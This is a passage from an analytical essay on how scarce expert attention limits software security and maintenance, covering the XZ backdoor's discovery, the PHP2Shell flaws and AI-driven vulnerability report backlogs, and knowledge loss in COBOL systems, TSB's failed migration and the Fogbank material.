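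Several of the experts in DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* thought that open source had helped expose the backdoor. Aeva Black, then at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, called the case an example of the open-source model working, because an unaffiliated outsider had found the backdoor before it spread widely. Tobie Langel, a board member of the OpenJS Foundation, thought the investigation could never have taken place with closed software. That slightly overstates the case, because Freund did much of his tracing on the running program, with tools that also work on closed software. But he first assumed the fault was Debian's, and he needed the public archives and history to show that it came from xz's own releases. He also didn't need a company's permission to publish.

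The security writer Bruce Schneier, by contrast, wrote in *XZ Utils Backdoor* that the world "got really lucky" and that the discovery was pretty much accidental. Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council, another of DFRLab's experts, objected that many eyes help only if they are actually looking, and compared the reliance on lone analysts to a football team that needs outstanding individual performances to win. A Linux kernel developer had raised the same doubt in *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), asking how many potential reviewers will look at a given piece of code, and how many of them could find the bug.

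There is some evidence against Linus's Law as a general rule. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) cites a study in which more collaboration was associated with more security flaws, though this may only mean that large, busy programs have more of both. A more serious problem is that the law is about accidental mistakes. Suppose reviewers carefully read 99 per cent of a project's files. If mistakes fall evenly, about 1 per cent of them land in the unread files, but an attacker who knows the reviewers' habits can put the harmful part there every time. More readers with the same habits would leave the same files unread, which is a common-cause failure.

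The two readings are partly about different things. Openness let Freund, an outsider, trace a slowdown to its cause in days and warn everyone. But the slowdown came from the attacker's sloppiness, and a faster backdoor would have given Freund nothing to investigate. Nobody whose job included checking xz stopped the releases, so the luck reading is the better one for ordinary code review.

It is still unclear how much the discovery of the backdoor depended on luck. Many people were running test versions, and the backdoor had caused problems in at least two places within five weeks, so someone else might have found it by the summer. But the second release had already removed the clearest warning sign.

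The xz case alone can't show how reliably open-source communities catch backdoors, because a backdoor becomes known only if somebody catches it or it does visible damage. One known case suggests about one attempt if communities catch nearly all such attacks, but about ten, with nine still in place, if they catch one in ten.

A thorough search of old releases would help to separate these possibilities. Finding nothing would favour openness, while finding a backdoor that had sat in stable software for years would favour luck. Programmers have written a scanner that checks distributions' packages for code like the xz backdoor, but *Beneath the Mask* (2025) noted that nobody had yet tried to automate a search for contributors who behaved like Jia Tan. Such searches will miss attacks that don't resemble the xz one. Projects could get more direct evidence by agreeing to have harmless faults planted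 in their test releases, then recording how many were found, how soon, and whether by an assigned reviewer or someone who happened to notice them.

### Similar approaches to other projects

Two weeks after Freund's message, Ginn and Arasaratnam, the heads of two open-source foundations, warned that xz was probably not an isolated case. Their *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* reported that the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after widely used JavaScript projects, had received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders urged the foundation to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" in one project and wanted to become maintainers, though they had done little work on the project. The foundation gave them no access. Its staff noticed the same pattern at two JavaScript projects outside the foundation and alerted those projects' leaders and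 CISA.

In this case, the people responsible did catch the attempt. The emails went to a council with a security policy, so no single exhausted person had to refuse. But the senders were much cruder than Jia Tan, who did years of useful work before getting any rights, so the foundation's success is weak evidence of how it would have treated a patient attacker.

The method was not new. Scott pointed to earlier cases in which attackers asked overworked owners for control of a project and got it. He suspected that the reports of such approaches after xz were mostly due to people now looking for them, and less to imitators. Gordon Messmer, a software developer, had seen the same thing happen repeatedly after projects changed hands in the main JavaScript and Python package repositories and among browser extensions.

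### Copies that stayed online

Withdrawing the bad releases did not remove every copy. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (August 2025) listed more than 35 infected images, or ready-to-run software bundles, on Docker Hub, the main public library for them. Twelve were official Debian images from March 2024, and other people had built the rest from infected ones. Binarly, a security company, had checked only a small part of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million image collections.

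TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images* reported that Debian's maintainers declined to delete their infected Docker images, which they regarded as "historical artifacts". The danger is small, because an attacker would need the secret key and a network connection to a machine running the login service from one of these images. Binarly also sells tools for finding such files. Still, some of the infected images were the newest version in their collections, so a user who took the latest one would have got the backdoor.

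### Changes to how releases are built and checked

Some changes aimed to close the gap between the code people review and the code they install. Arch Linux switched to building xz from its repository on the day Debian withdrew it. PostgreSQL has made its release archives reproducible, so anyone can rebuild one from the public code and should get an identical file. Malka proposes a check that doesn't need the maintainer's help, which is to build the program from both the archive and the repository and compare the results. Harmless extras in the archive, such as manuals, should not affect the finished program, so a mismatch would be a reason to investigate. People can run this comparison without understanding xz, though explaining a mismatch would still take someone who does.

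Debian's developers disagreed about how much it would have helped to check release tarballs against the git repository or to build from the repository directly. In the Debian mailing list's *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the whole backdoor there. Another developer replied that more people build and test from the repository, so somebody might have noticed sooner. Both are probably right, because these measures would force an attacker to put the harmful code somewhere more public, but a reviewer would still have to recognise it.

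In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, Kekäläinen audited Debian's handling of xz in autumn 2025. He found that 93 per cent of Debian's packages had their packaging files in its shared repository system, but that nothing forced those files to match what packagers uploaded. The podcast Open Source Security (2025) discussed his audit and described the attack as nearly impossible to detect.

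Other proposals concern the people who maintain the software. Lins and colleagues suggest that anyone promoted to maintainer might have to prove their identity, as Debian's developers do by meeting in person. They concede that attackers can steal identities or bribe their owners, and that naming maintainers could endanger those who work on privacy tools in hostile countries. They also suggest requiring a second person to approve each change, who in the case of xz would have been Collin.

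Xz benefited from the attention. Collin published clean versions in May 2024, and a long-standing contributor became the second maintainer. When Przymus and Durieux studied the aftermath, the project had attracted new contributors and was more active than before Jia Tan arrived. Large users have drawn different lessons. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a July 2025 meeting of US government staff stressed the importance of knowing who had written a piece of software. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that some company representatives at a similar meeting that March said they now treated every change as possibly malicious. Jia Tan's long record of good work would have satisfied many people who judge by reputation. Treating every change as hostile avoids that mistake, but it takes far more of the reviewers' time, and Collin did not have enough time even to review well-intentioned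 changes.

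## What happens when problems arrive faster than the few experts can handle them?

Nearly 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP. Facebook, Wikipedia and Etsy use it or began with it, as Quintin notes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (2026). Unlike xz, PHP is supported by a non-profit, the PHP Foundation, which pays some of its developers. On 21 October 2026 the project released fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. A PHP developer had seen the first signs of one of them two years earlier.

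### The fault that PHP's developers found in 2024

In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, paid for PHP's first outside security audit in years, which the security company Quarkslab carried out. While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab reported, a core developer noticed another in how PHP handles running out of memory. This account comes from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

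PHP gives each request, such as a visitor opening a page, a limited amount of memory. When a request hits the limit, PHP immediately abandons it and cleans up. If this happens while PHP is building certain internal data, PHP later treats the half-built data as complete. An attacker who can trigger this may be able to use the damage to run code. In the second, related flaw, PHP could keep the address of something in the old request's memory after a fatal error and use it during the next request, when that memory was no longer valid.

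In 2024 the developers could imagine an attack using the memory fault but found no practical one, and they gave priority to other problems with obvious consequences. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. The PHP Foundation gives a less flattering account, in which the security team tried to fix the memory fault but could not agree how. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that one repair would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to knock sites offline, and a third required changes to thousands of extensions written by other people. Work on the fix stalled and restarted for months.

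The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both the team's decision-making and its lack of resources. These causes need different remedies.

The team decided by consensus, so any member could block a fix, but leaving the fault in place needed no one's consent. Suppose one member rejects any fix that breaks programs, a second rejects any fix that allows the new attack, and a third thinks coordinating thousands of extensions is hopeless. All three want the fault fixed, but together they block every fix. The security team has since begun deciding by majority vote. That would have broken the deadlock, but it might also have produced a bad fix, which the members had good reason to fear because so many sites run the software.

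Few developers knew PHP's engine well enough to work on the repair, and they had many other duties. PHP's truck factor of 18 did not show how few people could judge a change to memory management. According to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), three developers did the work in the engine's code when the repair became urgent. More specialists could have built and tested the competing repairs sooner, but under a consensus rule, more people would also have been able to object.

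The Foundation also appeals for money in its post, so it has a reason to stress the lack of resources. Its criticism of the team's decision-making is easier to believe, because it had little to gain from admitting those problems.

### Ten weeks to a release

On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began auditing PHP under a programme run by OpenAI. Twelve days later it reported a working attack with the same cause as the 2024 fault. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and another security company, Wiz, reported further ways to attack on 24 August. AI had helped the researchers find the flaws, which had been in PHP for a decade, according to Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026).

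Everyone working on security at the Foundation immediately made fixing the fault their top priority. The team had gained one developer in July to help with reports but still had few engine specialists, so the main change was proof of the danger. A specialist with a few weeks free to attack the fault might have produced that proof in 2024, although the AI tools of the time were much weaker.

The repair still took ten weeks. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, told Barnes that the same mistake could occur in many places in the code and that missing one would have required another release. PHP publishes only source code, so Debian, Red Hat and other suppliers also needed time to prepare versions that people could install. The team helped fix old versions that PHP no longer supports, and companies such as Cloudflare prepared filters to block attacks on sites that were slow to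 update.

All this required many people to keep a secret. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). On the afternoon of 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, without technical details. The project brought the release forward from 22 to 21 October, but no further, because suppliers were still packaging the fix. Constantin reports that Calif accidentally published a video of its attack that evening. Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software images, then released patched copies more than six hours early. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw, and Dusch said people can now turn a patch into an attack much faster than before.

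Government websites across Europe went offline on release day while their operators rushed to update. The wave of mass break-ins that Whittaker had expected did not come at first, though much of the web was still unpatched at the end of October. But Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government. The Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, told Reuters that the Foundation had no evidence that anyone had successfully exploited the flaws before they became public. Her statement is compatible with Amazon's record of an attempt, because she referred only to successful exploitation.

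Two days after the release, PHP had to warn users about a related flaw in how it tracks file uploads. Dusch thought it was minor by comparison. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that the fix was due on 19 November.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

Other reports kept arriving while the team worked on the memory fault. A backlog grows whenever reports arrive faster than experts clear them:

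backlog next week = backlog this week + A − C,

where A is the number of reports that arrive in a week and C is the number that the experts can clear.

The PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities in the 15 weeks from 1 July to 14 October, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). It closed another 106 reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a vulnerability. If each published vulnerability came from one report, the total is 121 reports, or about eight a week. The Open Source Security Foundation's technology chief estimates that a popular open-source project used to get two or three a week (Axios, *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026).

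Daubois does not say how long a report takes to assess. At one expert-day each, eight reports fill more than one person's working week before anyone has written a patch. A single full-time expert would clear five, so the backlog would grow by three a week and reach 45 after 15 weeks. A report that arrived then would wait nine weeks for its turn. The number of experts needed depends heavily on the assumed time per report:

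| Time per report | Expert-days needed each week | Full-time experts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 0.2 |
| Half a day | 4 | 0.8 |
| 1 day | 8 | 1.6 |
| 2 days | 16 | 3.2 |

Patching the 15 vulnerabilities would require another full-time expert if each fix took five days. The true load was probably higher, because these figures cover only the reports that the team finished, and Daubois says that a backlog remained.

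Matching capacity to the average number of reports is not enough either, because reports come in bursts. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals and one person serving them, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(C − A), where C is capacity and A is the arrival rate. If eight reports arrive a week, each takes half a week on average when the expert can clear ten a week, a full week when the expert can clear nine, and two weeks when the expert can clear 8.5. A team that is barely keeping up therefore falls far behind if it loses a little capacity. PHP lost a lot of capacity in August, when everyone prioritized the memory fault.

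Triage, which means sorting incoming reports into real, duplicate, invalid and urgent, is supposed to save the experts' time, but much of it needs an expert. Only about one in eight of the reports PHP dealt with led to a published vulnerability. Daubois writes that ruling out a crash that can't be reproduced takes as long as confirming a real bug. The team uses AI models to help spot duplicates and choose what to read first, but people make every final judgement. Closing a report does not always end the work. Barron (2026) explains in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that in September the Foundation took on a developer for a short period to deal with reported weaknesses that were not vulnerabilities but were still worth fixing.

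Triage decisions can also go out of date. PHP's developers gave the memory fault a low priority in 2024 because nobody knew how to exploit it. That judgement depended on the skill and effort an attack would take, and AI tools have since reduced both. Other projects presumably have old reports that they set aside for the same reason. Someone would have to reread them to find out which are now dangerous, and counts of new reports don't include that work.

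### From false reports to good ones

The program curl transfers data over the internet and has many billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described two quite different floods of reports.

The early reports to curl were confident and polite but false, Stenberg (2026) recounts in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides from an October talk. They described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. Saying "this isn't real" many times a day wore the maintainers out. On 1 February 2026, curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws, and left the platform that ran it.

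By April, curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports", according to Stenberg. Removing the payments may have put off people who were sending in whatever a chatbot produced, but the models were improving at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement at curl came from ending the bounty. On one academic benchmark, models went from finding under 20 per cent of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

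Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, cites curl as evidence that the problem can ease, but Stenberg's October slides are gloomier. Good reports now arrive in large numbers, and each takes hours or days to assess. This is longer than a worse report takes, presumably because a maintainer cannot dismiss a good one at a glance. Many describe a real bug that is not a security flaw, since the tools are still weak at judging what an attacker could do with it. Others are duplicates, because several people have run the same tools on the same code. Few include a fix. Stenberg lists more than two dozen other projects with the same trouble, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, and predicts that "backlogs will grow".

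He also expects the wave to slow eventually. That would happen if the tools are mostly working through a stock of old mistakes, like the ten-year-old flaws in PHP. But developers keep adding new code, and better tools may find mistakes that current tools miss.

Stenberg finds that once someone has confirmed a flaw in curl, the fix is usually quick. With PHP's memory fault, developers knew roughly what was wrong for two years but could not settle on a fix. This is probably because a mistake in one function can often be corrected there, whereas a change to how PHP handles memory affects nearly every request and thousands of extensions, and few people can foresee the results.

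### Checking reports before maintainers see them

Whoever runs the AI tool can check its findings before reporting them. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and its owner Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026).

A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each problem was real and worked out a solution before anyone contacted the maintainers. The manual checks took about two days per project, or 12 days in all. That is about an hour of work per report sent if one researcher worked on each project, or most of a day if all seven did.

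By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had appeared in official releases. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that just reading and understanding an ordinary security report used to take 30 to 60 minutes, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient. A maintainer of Netty, a toolkit for network software, said finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time.

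These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but GitHub and Microsoft sell AI coding and security tools, and the pilot had no comparison group of projects that received unchecked reports. All six projects also belonged to a GitHub funding scheme, so they may have been better prepared than most. The pilot moved much of the judging from the maintainers to seven other experts, and such experts are also scarce.

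Over six months, Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software, but its staff reviewed only about 6,000. The company wrote that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity". It now offers to send projects the models' findings on request, without human review. *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic's page for that service, acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle and recommends the service only to those that are keeping up. Those projects may benefit from hearing of serious flaws sooner, but checking the findings becomes their job again.

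### What the load does to maintainers

Besides security reports, PHP receives nearly twice as many proposed code changes as it did a year ago, and Barron told Reuters that the number of contributors had not doubled. Barron is the Foundation's only full-time employee, and most of its 14 contractors work part-time.

In 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers. Zorz reports that respondents estimated about one in four proposed changes was low-quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the figure was close to a third. These large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, despite having more potential reviewers. Their maintainers ranked burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work, while maintainers of smaller projects worried most about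 code quality.

The survey is small and relies on people's own estimates. "Low-quality or AI-generated" is also an awkward category, because it groups careful changes written with AI together with poor work. Six in ten contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it. Even if they all do, a maintainer who doesn't know them can't tell this from the submission.

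A large project's extra contributors can share the reviewing only if they understand its core. More than half of the maintainers said that AI had not improved trust within their community. Maintainers also have to mentor newcomers, and more of them thought that newcomers now needed extra mentoring than thought they needed less.

### Finding is cheap, judging is not

Reporting a flaw used to take enough skill and effort to limit the number of reports. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes the change: "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not."

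Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting them at half an hour each would take an engineer 1,780 hours, or most of a working year, and cost about $128,000 before anyone fixed anything. The company has an interest in making raw scans look wasteful, and a sensible team would start with the 1,000 findings marked as serious, but sorting those would still take 500 hours.

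GitHub's claim is a little too strong. AI users in the Linux Foundation survey said it cut their review time by more than 40 per cent. If that held for PHP, where proposed changes have nearly doubled, total review time would still have risen by up to a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The savings also shrink as the work gets harder, and about one in five developers said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks, which only a few people can do.

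An expert can sometimes save time by writing down what a whole group of faults has in common. After the October release, Sebastian Bergmann, who created PHP's most widely used testing tool, turned the second PHP2Shell flaw into a rule that a program can check: nothing that remains after a request ends may point into that request's memory. *The wrong crash* (Bergmann, 2026) explains why PHP's own checks had missed such faults despite more than 20,000 test files. For example, the tool that feeds PHP unusual input ran one request at a time, and the damage appears only in the next one. This was a common-cause failure, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped.

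Two weeks after the release, Bergmann's program found a new flaw in the code that handles time zones, rated 9.2 out of 10, the same as PHP2Shell. PHP released the fix on 19 November. His check can now run on every new version of PHP with little effort, and it identifies the variable at fault, which spares the developers much of the diagnosis. Writing the rule required someone who already knew how PHP manages memory between requests, and the rule covers only that kind of fault.

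## What is lost when the people who understand an old system leave?

Many banks and government agencies depend on programs that nobody on their staff knows as well as Bergmann knows PHP. Much of this software is written in COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language), a programming language designed in 1959. Banks use it to add customers, run cash machines and process payrolls. Since 1973, the US government has processed student aid applications with a COBOL system about a million lines long, according to Fortune (2023).

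Organisations keep these programs mainly because they work. They usually run on mainframes, large computers that reliably handle huge numbers of transactions, and decades of use have exposed many of the programs' faults. Replacing such a program is slow and expensive. Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and more than A$1 billion on a new core system, according to a Reuters story quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Business Press Waking Up to Bank Legacy IT Risk* (2017).

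### How much of banking runs on COBOL?

The figure usually cited is 43 per cent, but it is unclear what survey, if any, produced it. Skinner (2024), a blogger on banking technology, had cited it seven years earlier, then found it again in PCMag, which had taken it from a 2022 journal article. Skinner applied it to the global financial system. *Human–AI Collaboration in the Modernization of COBOL-Based Legacy Systems* (Melo, Polónia and Teixeira, 2025) applies it to American banks in 2017. The dates suggest that the figure spread from an April 2017 Reuters story, reprinted in Firstpost as *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT 'cowboys' ride into sunset* (2017), but that is a guess.

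Writers often say that COBOL handles 95 per cent of cash machine transactions and 80 per cent of card payments made in person. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* attributes both figures to companies that keep COBOL systems running, which benefit if the language seems indispensable. An anonymous contributor to Slashdot's *Are We Overestimating the Number of COBOL Transactions Each Day?* (2021) traced the 95 per cent to a 1997 survey by the research company DataPro. Only 421 companies took part, all mainframe owners, and DataPro scaled their answers up to the whole world. The original finding may have been only that about 19 in 20 card companies with mainframes used them to process card payments. Nobody has confirmed this account. If it is right, the 95 per cent figure is 29 years old and never described cash machines in general.

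Estimates of how much COBOL exists are also uncertain. OpenText, a software vendor, puts the total between 220 billion and 800 billion lines.

A survey of 200 UK banks, reported by TechRound, found that 16 per cent still used software from the 1960s and nearly 40 per cent ran code from the 1970s. The survey is more recent, but it measured the age of the software rather than the language it was written in. COBOL is clearly common in the core systems of large banks, but there is no trustworthy figure for its share.

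### Reading a rule and knowing the reason for it

COBOL is unusually easy to read. A programmer can write a multiplication as MULTIPLY PRICE BY QUANTITY GIVING TOTAL, and must describe all the data before using it. Jay Moseley, a retired COBOL programmer, told DW that a reader could look at code programmers wrote 40 years earlier and work out "pretty much what they were doing and why they were doing it".

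It is often harder to find out why a rule exists than what it does. Suppose a bank's program contains a rule that accounts opened at branch 417 before April 1983 pay no monthly fee. Anyone who knows COBOL can read the rule in a minute, but the code would be the same whatever the reason for it. The bank may have promised the exemption to the customers of a smaller bank it was buying, or a court may have ordered it. Or a programmer may have added the rule to make up for an error in another program, which the bank has since switched off. In that last case the bank can safely delete the rule, but in the others deleting it would break a contract or defy a court.

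One programmer in the Slashdot discussion had worked on code like this. Everyone who knew why certain statements existed was long dead, and some of the code referred to departments and machines that the company had scrapped years before. Another replied that the employer, not the language, was to blame for losing the knowledge. That seems fair, since programmers in any language can write the reason for a rule next to it or leave it out.

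Colleges could train thousands of new COBOL programmers and still solve only part of the problem, because the reason for the branch 417 rule may be lost.

### What US auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has twice ranked the government's old computer systems. For *Information Technology* (2019), 24 agencies named 65 systems that needed modernising. GAO scored them on attributes such as age, running costs and security risk, and listed the ten worst. The Department of Education's system was 46 years old and ran on COBOL, which a "dwindling number of people" could support. The Department of Homeland Security's system had 168 high- or critical-risk security flaws.

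The hardware was often much newer than the software. The Treasury's system was 51 years old but ran on machines no more than four years old. Agencies can buy a new computer without understanding the program that runs on it, which may be why they had replaced the hardware and kept the software.

By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems. The three belonged to the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 'critical' legacy IT systems* (2025). Agencies expected to finish four more within a few years and to need five years or longer for another two, and they had no completion date for the last.

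That July, GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) gave a new list of 11 systems, which were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated languages and seven had known security flaws. The Environmental Protection Agency could not fix the flaws in its system without modernising it. GAO's summary mentions only this system as having that problem, although FedScoop implies that several did. Agencies had complete modernisation plans for three of the 11 systems, incomplete plans for six and none for the other two. Work had reportedly begun on seven of the eight systems without complete plans. GAO asked Congress to make such plans compulsory, but Congress had not done so by February 2026.

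These rankings rely on what agencies report about their own systems, and they don't count the people who understand each one. A system's age and programming language are rough substitutes for that count, since a 50-year-old system with a well-trained team may be easier to oversee than a ten-year-old one whose builders have left. But in GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), the agency's Kevin Walsh gives some direct support for the link between age and lost expertise. He says that old systems cost more partly because the staff who knew how to maintain them have often retired or left, and that modernisation projects often lack expertise as well as money.

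### What TSB's board could not judge

Replacing an old system ends the dependence on its last experts, but somebody has to judge whether the new one is ready. In April 2018 the British bank TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, left a platform owned by its former parent, Lloyds. SABIS, a subsidiary of TSB's Spanish owner, Sabadell, had built the new platform and would run it. TSB could not go back once the data had moved.

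Customers soon had trouble with the app, the website, the telephone service and the branches. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), TSB took until 10 December to return to normal. In just under a year it received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. The FCA fined it £29.75 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' soundness, fined it another £18.9 million.

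The FCA attributes the technical problems mainly to configuration, capacity and coding. Forgotten knowledge of the old platform did not cause the failure. The directors had to approve a new system that they could not inspect themselves, relying on assurances from people who had not checked it properly.

The new platform shared its work between two data centres so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use, but its IT department accepted SABIS's proposal to test only one. The department regarded this as a purely technical decision, and considered the danger that a full test might disrupt services already in use but overlooked the danger of not testing. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) adds that staff took the decision informally, kept no record of it and did not refer it upwards. TSB's former chief executive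 said it "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board", according to Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019). The FCA thinks the full test would probably have revealed a fault that later cut customers off from online banking.

The directors were given a 972-page memo on whether to proceed, which would take more than 32 hours to read at two minutes a page. The final test report arrived on the afternoon before they met. It mentioned the missing test, but only for digital services.

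TSB had also given up documents that a specialist would have needed to check SABIS's work. It accepted records of how the equipment was configured instead of insisting on design documents, and a specialist could not tell from those records whether SABIS had built what it designed. Two months before the move, TSB stopped requiring even a full set of those records. SABIS depended on 85 other companies. Its letter about the platform's readiness, and the confirmations from its main suppliers, were partly about work they still expected to finish.

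TSB commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May (2019) to investigate. In passages quoted by Credit Strategy, the firm concluded that neither the platform nor SABIS had been ready, and that the board had not raised "certain additional common sense challenges". A director needs no knowledge of data centres to ask why a project that kept falling behind schedule would now be ready on time, or how the tests differed from a normal working day. TSB had admitted in 2017 that its first target date was "based on very little information". The board therefore deserves some of the blame, but even a good question may not uncover a decision that the people answering did not consider a risk.

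TSB did not assess SABIS as it would have assessed an outside supplier, because both belonged to the same group, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider*. Even after the failure, Slaughter and May met "obstacles and difficulties" in analysing the platform's defects, according to Tech Monitor's report on the firm's 262-page review.

The regulators were further from the details than the board. At the start, the PRA warned TSB that a serious failure could do particular harm to such a young brand, and it expected careful planning and testing. Both regulators published their notices more than four years after the move, and the notices focus on what TSB did wrong. If the regulators were relying on TSB's reports in April 2018, they had little chance of noticing the missing test, because TSB had not recorded the decision to drop it.

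### Fogbank, a recipe that no longer worked

Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. In 2000 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, needed more of it to refurbish old warheads. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The original factory was also gone, apart from a pilot plant for small test quantities.

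NNSA built a new factory and reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records. In March 2007, it discovered problems with the final batches. *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, from The War Zone, recounts the explanation published in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal. The old process had left in an impurity that Fogbank needed to work, and the new process removed too much of it. NNSA then changed the process to restore the impurity.

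The original team had never documented or controlled this impurity, so its members probably did not know that it mattered. The old factory made good Fogbank because its methods happened to leave the right residue. If they did not know, neither fuller notes nor a long handover from the retiring staff would have helped. Much of their other skill was presumably tacit, and could have passed from one worker to another if production had continued.

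The first refurbished warhead was a year late. GAO put the overrun at $69 million, made up of $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute material and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

Lost know-how explains only part of the cost. An unrealistic building schedule and a dispute over safety rules delayed the new factory by about a year, which halved the time for relearning the process. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read GAO's findings as showing that bad management did at least as much harm as the shortage of trained people. NNSA had also dropped the idea of a substitute in 2000 because it had made Fogbank before and was sure it could do so again, although its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against that assumption.

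NNSA denied losing the recipe for FOGBANK. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it admitted only that retirements had made the work harder. This can be reconciled with GAO's account, because NNSA had a recipe of sorts, but following it produced the wrong material.

The GAO audit also describes a simpler failure of oversight on a different weapon, the B61 bomb. The Air Force had appointed an officer to follow NNSA's refurbishment of the bomb, but Air Force officials said the officer lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job and did not report serious concerns about the testing. The Air Force did not object to the missing tests until NNSA was preparing for full production. NNSA agreed to run more tests, but planned to finish them after the refurbished bombs were back in the stockpile.

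### Can AI recover what old code was for?

IBM's shares fell sharply in February 2026 after Anthropic claimed that its coding tools could greatly reduce the time needed to understand and update old systems. Miller (2026) explains in *The mainframe moment* that such tools explore old code, document it and translate it into newer languages, but gives no measurements of how well they do this. The fall in the share price is evidence of what investors expected, but we can learn little from it about how the tools perform on a bank's code.

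*Letter From Gwen S. Moore and Suzan K. DelBene* describes a May 2025 briefing that congressional staff received from staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration set up to cut costs and modernise federal technology. The department's staff said they were excited about using AI on the Treasury's old systems. The congressional staff also heard that the tax agency, the IRS, was abandoning efforts to modernise its source code and would maintain the old systems. That makes understanding the code more important, because someone will have to keep changing it as tax law changes.

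Moore and DelBene, both members of Congress, doubted that AI was reliable enough. They cited a study by the research organisation METR in which AI completed tasks only half the time. But METR chose that success rate as the threshold for measuring how long a task a model can complete, and the study was not about COBOL.

Describing what code does is the easier task, and today's models are good at it. Organisations also have a sound way to check a translation, which is to run the old and new programs on the same transactions and compare the results. If the new program charges no fee to the old customers of branch 417, it has copied that rule correctly, whether or not anyone knows why it exists. But the comparison covers only situations that arise during the trial, so a mistake in a rule for leap years could go undetected in a test on ten million transactions in March.

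A model needs evidence from outside the code to work out what the code was meant to do. It can search decades of contracts, letters and change requests for a mention of branch 417, probably faster and more thoroughly than a person could. If nobody wrote down the reason for the branch, the model has to guess, and a wrong guess can be as convincing as a documented answer.

A bank can move its programs to a new language without knowing these reasons, as long as it copies everything, including the mistakes. The danger comes when someone corrects what looks like a mistake. Suppose an old program rounds interest in a strange way, and a second program corrects for it. A tool that "fixes" the rounding in the first program will make customers' balances wrong, for much the same reason that purer Fogbank did not work.

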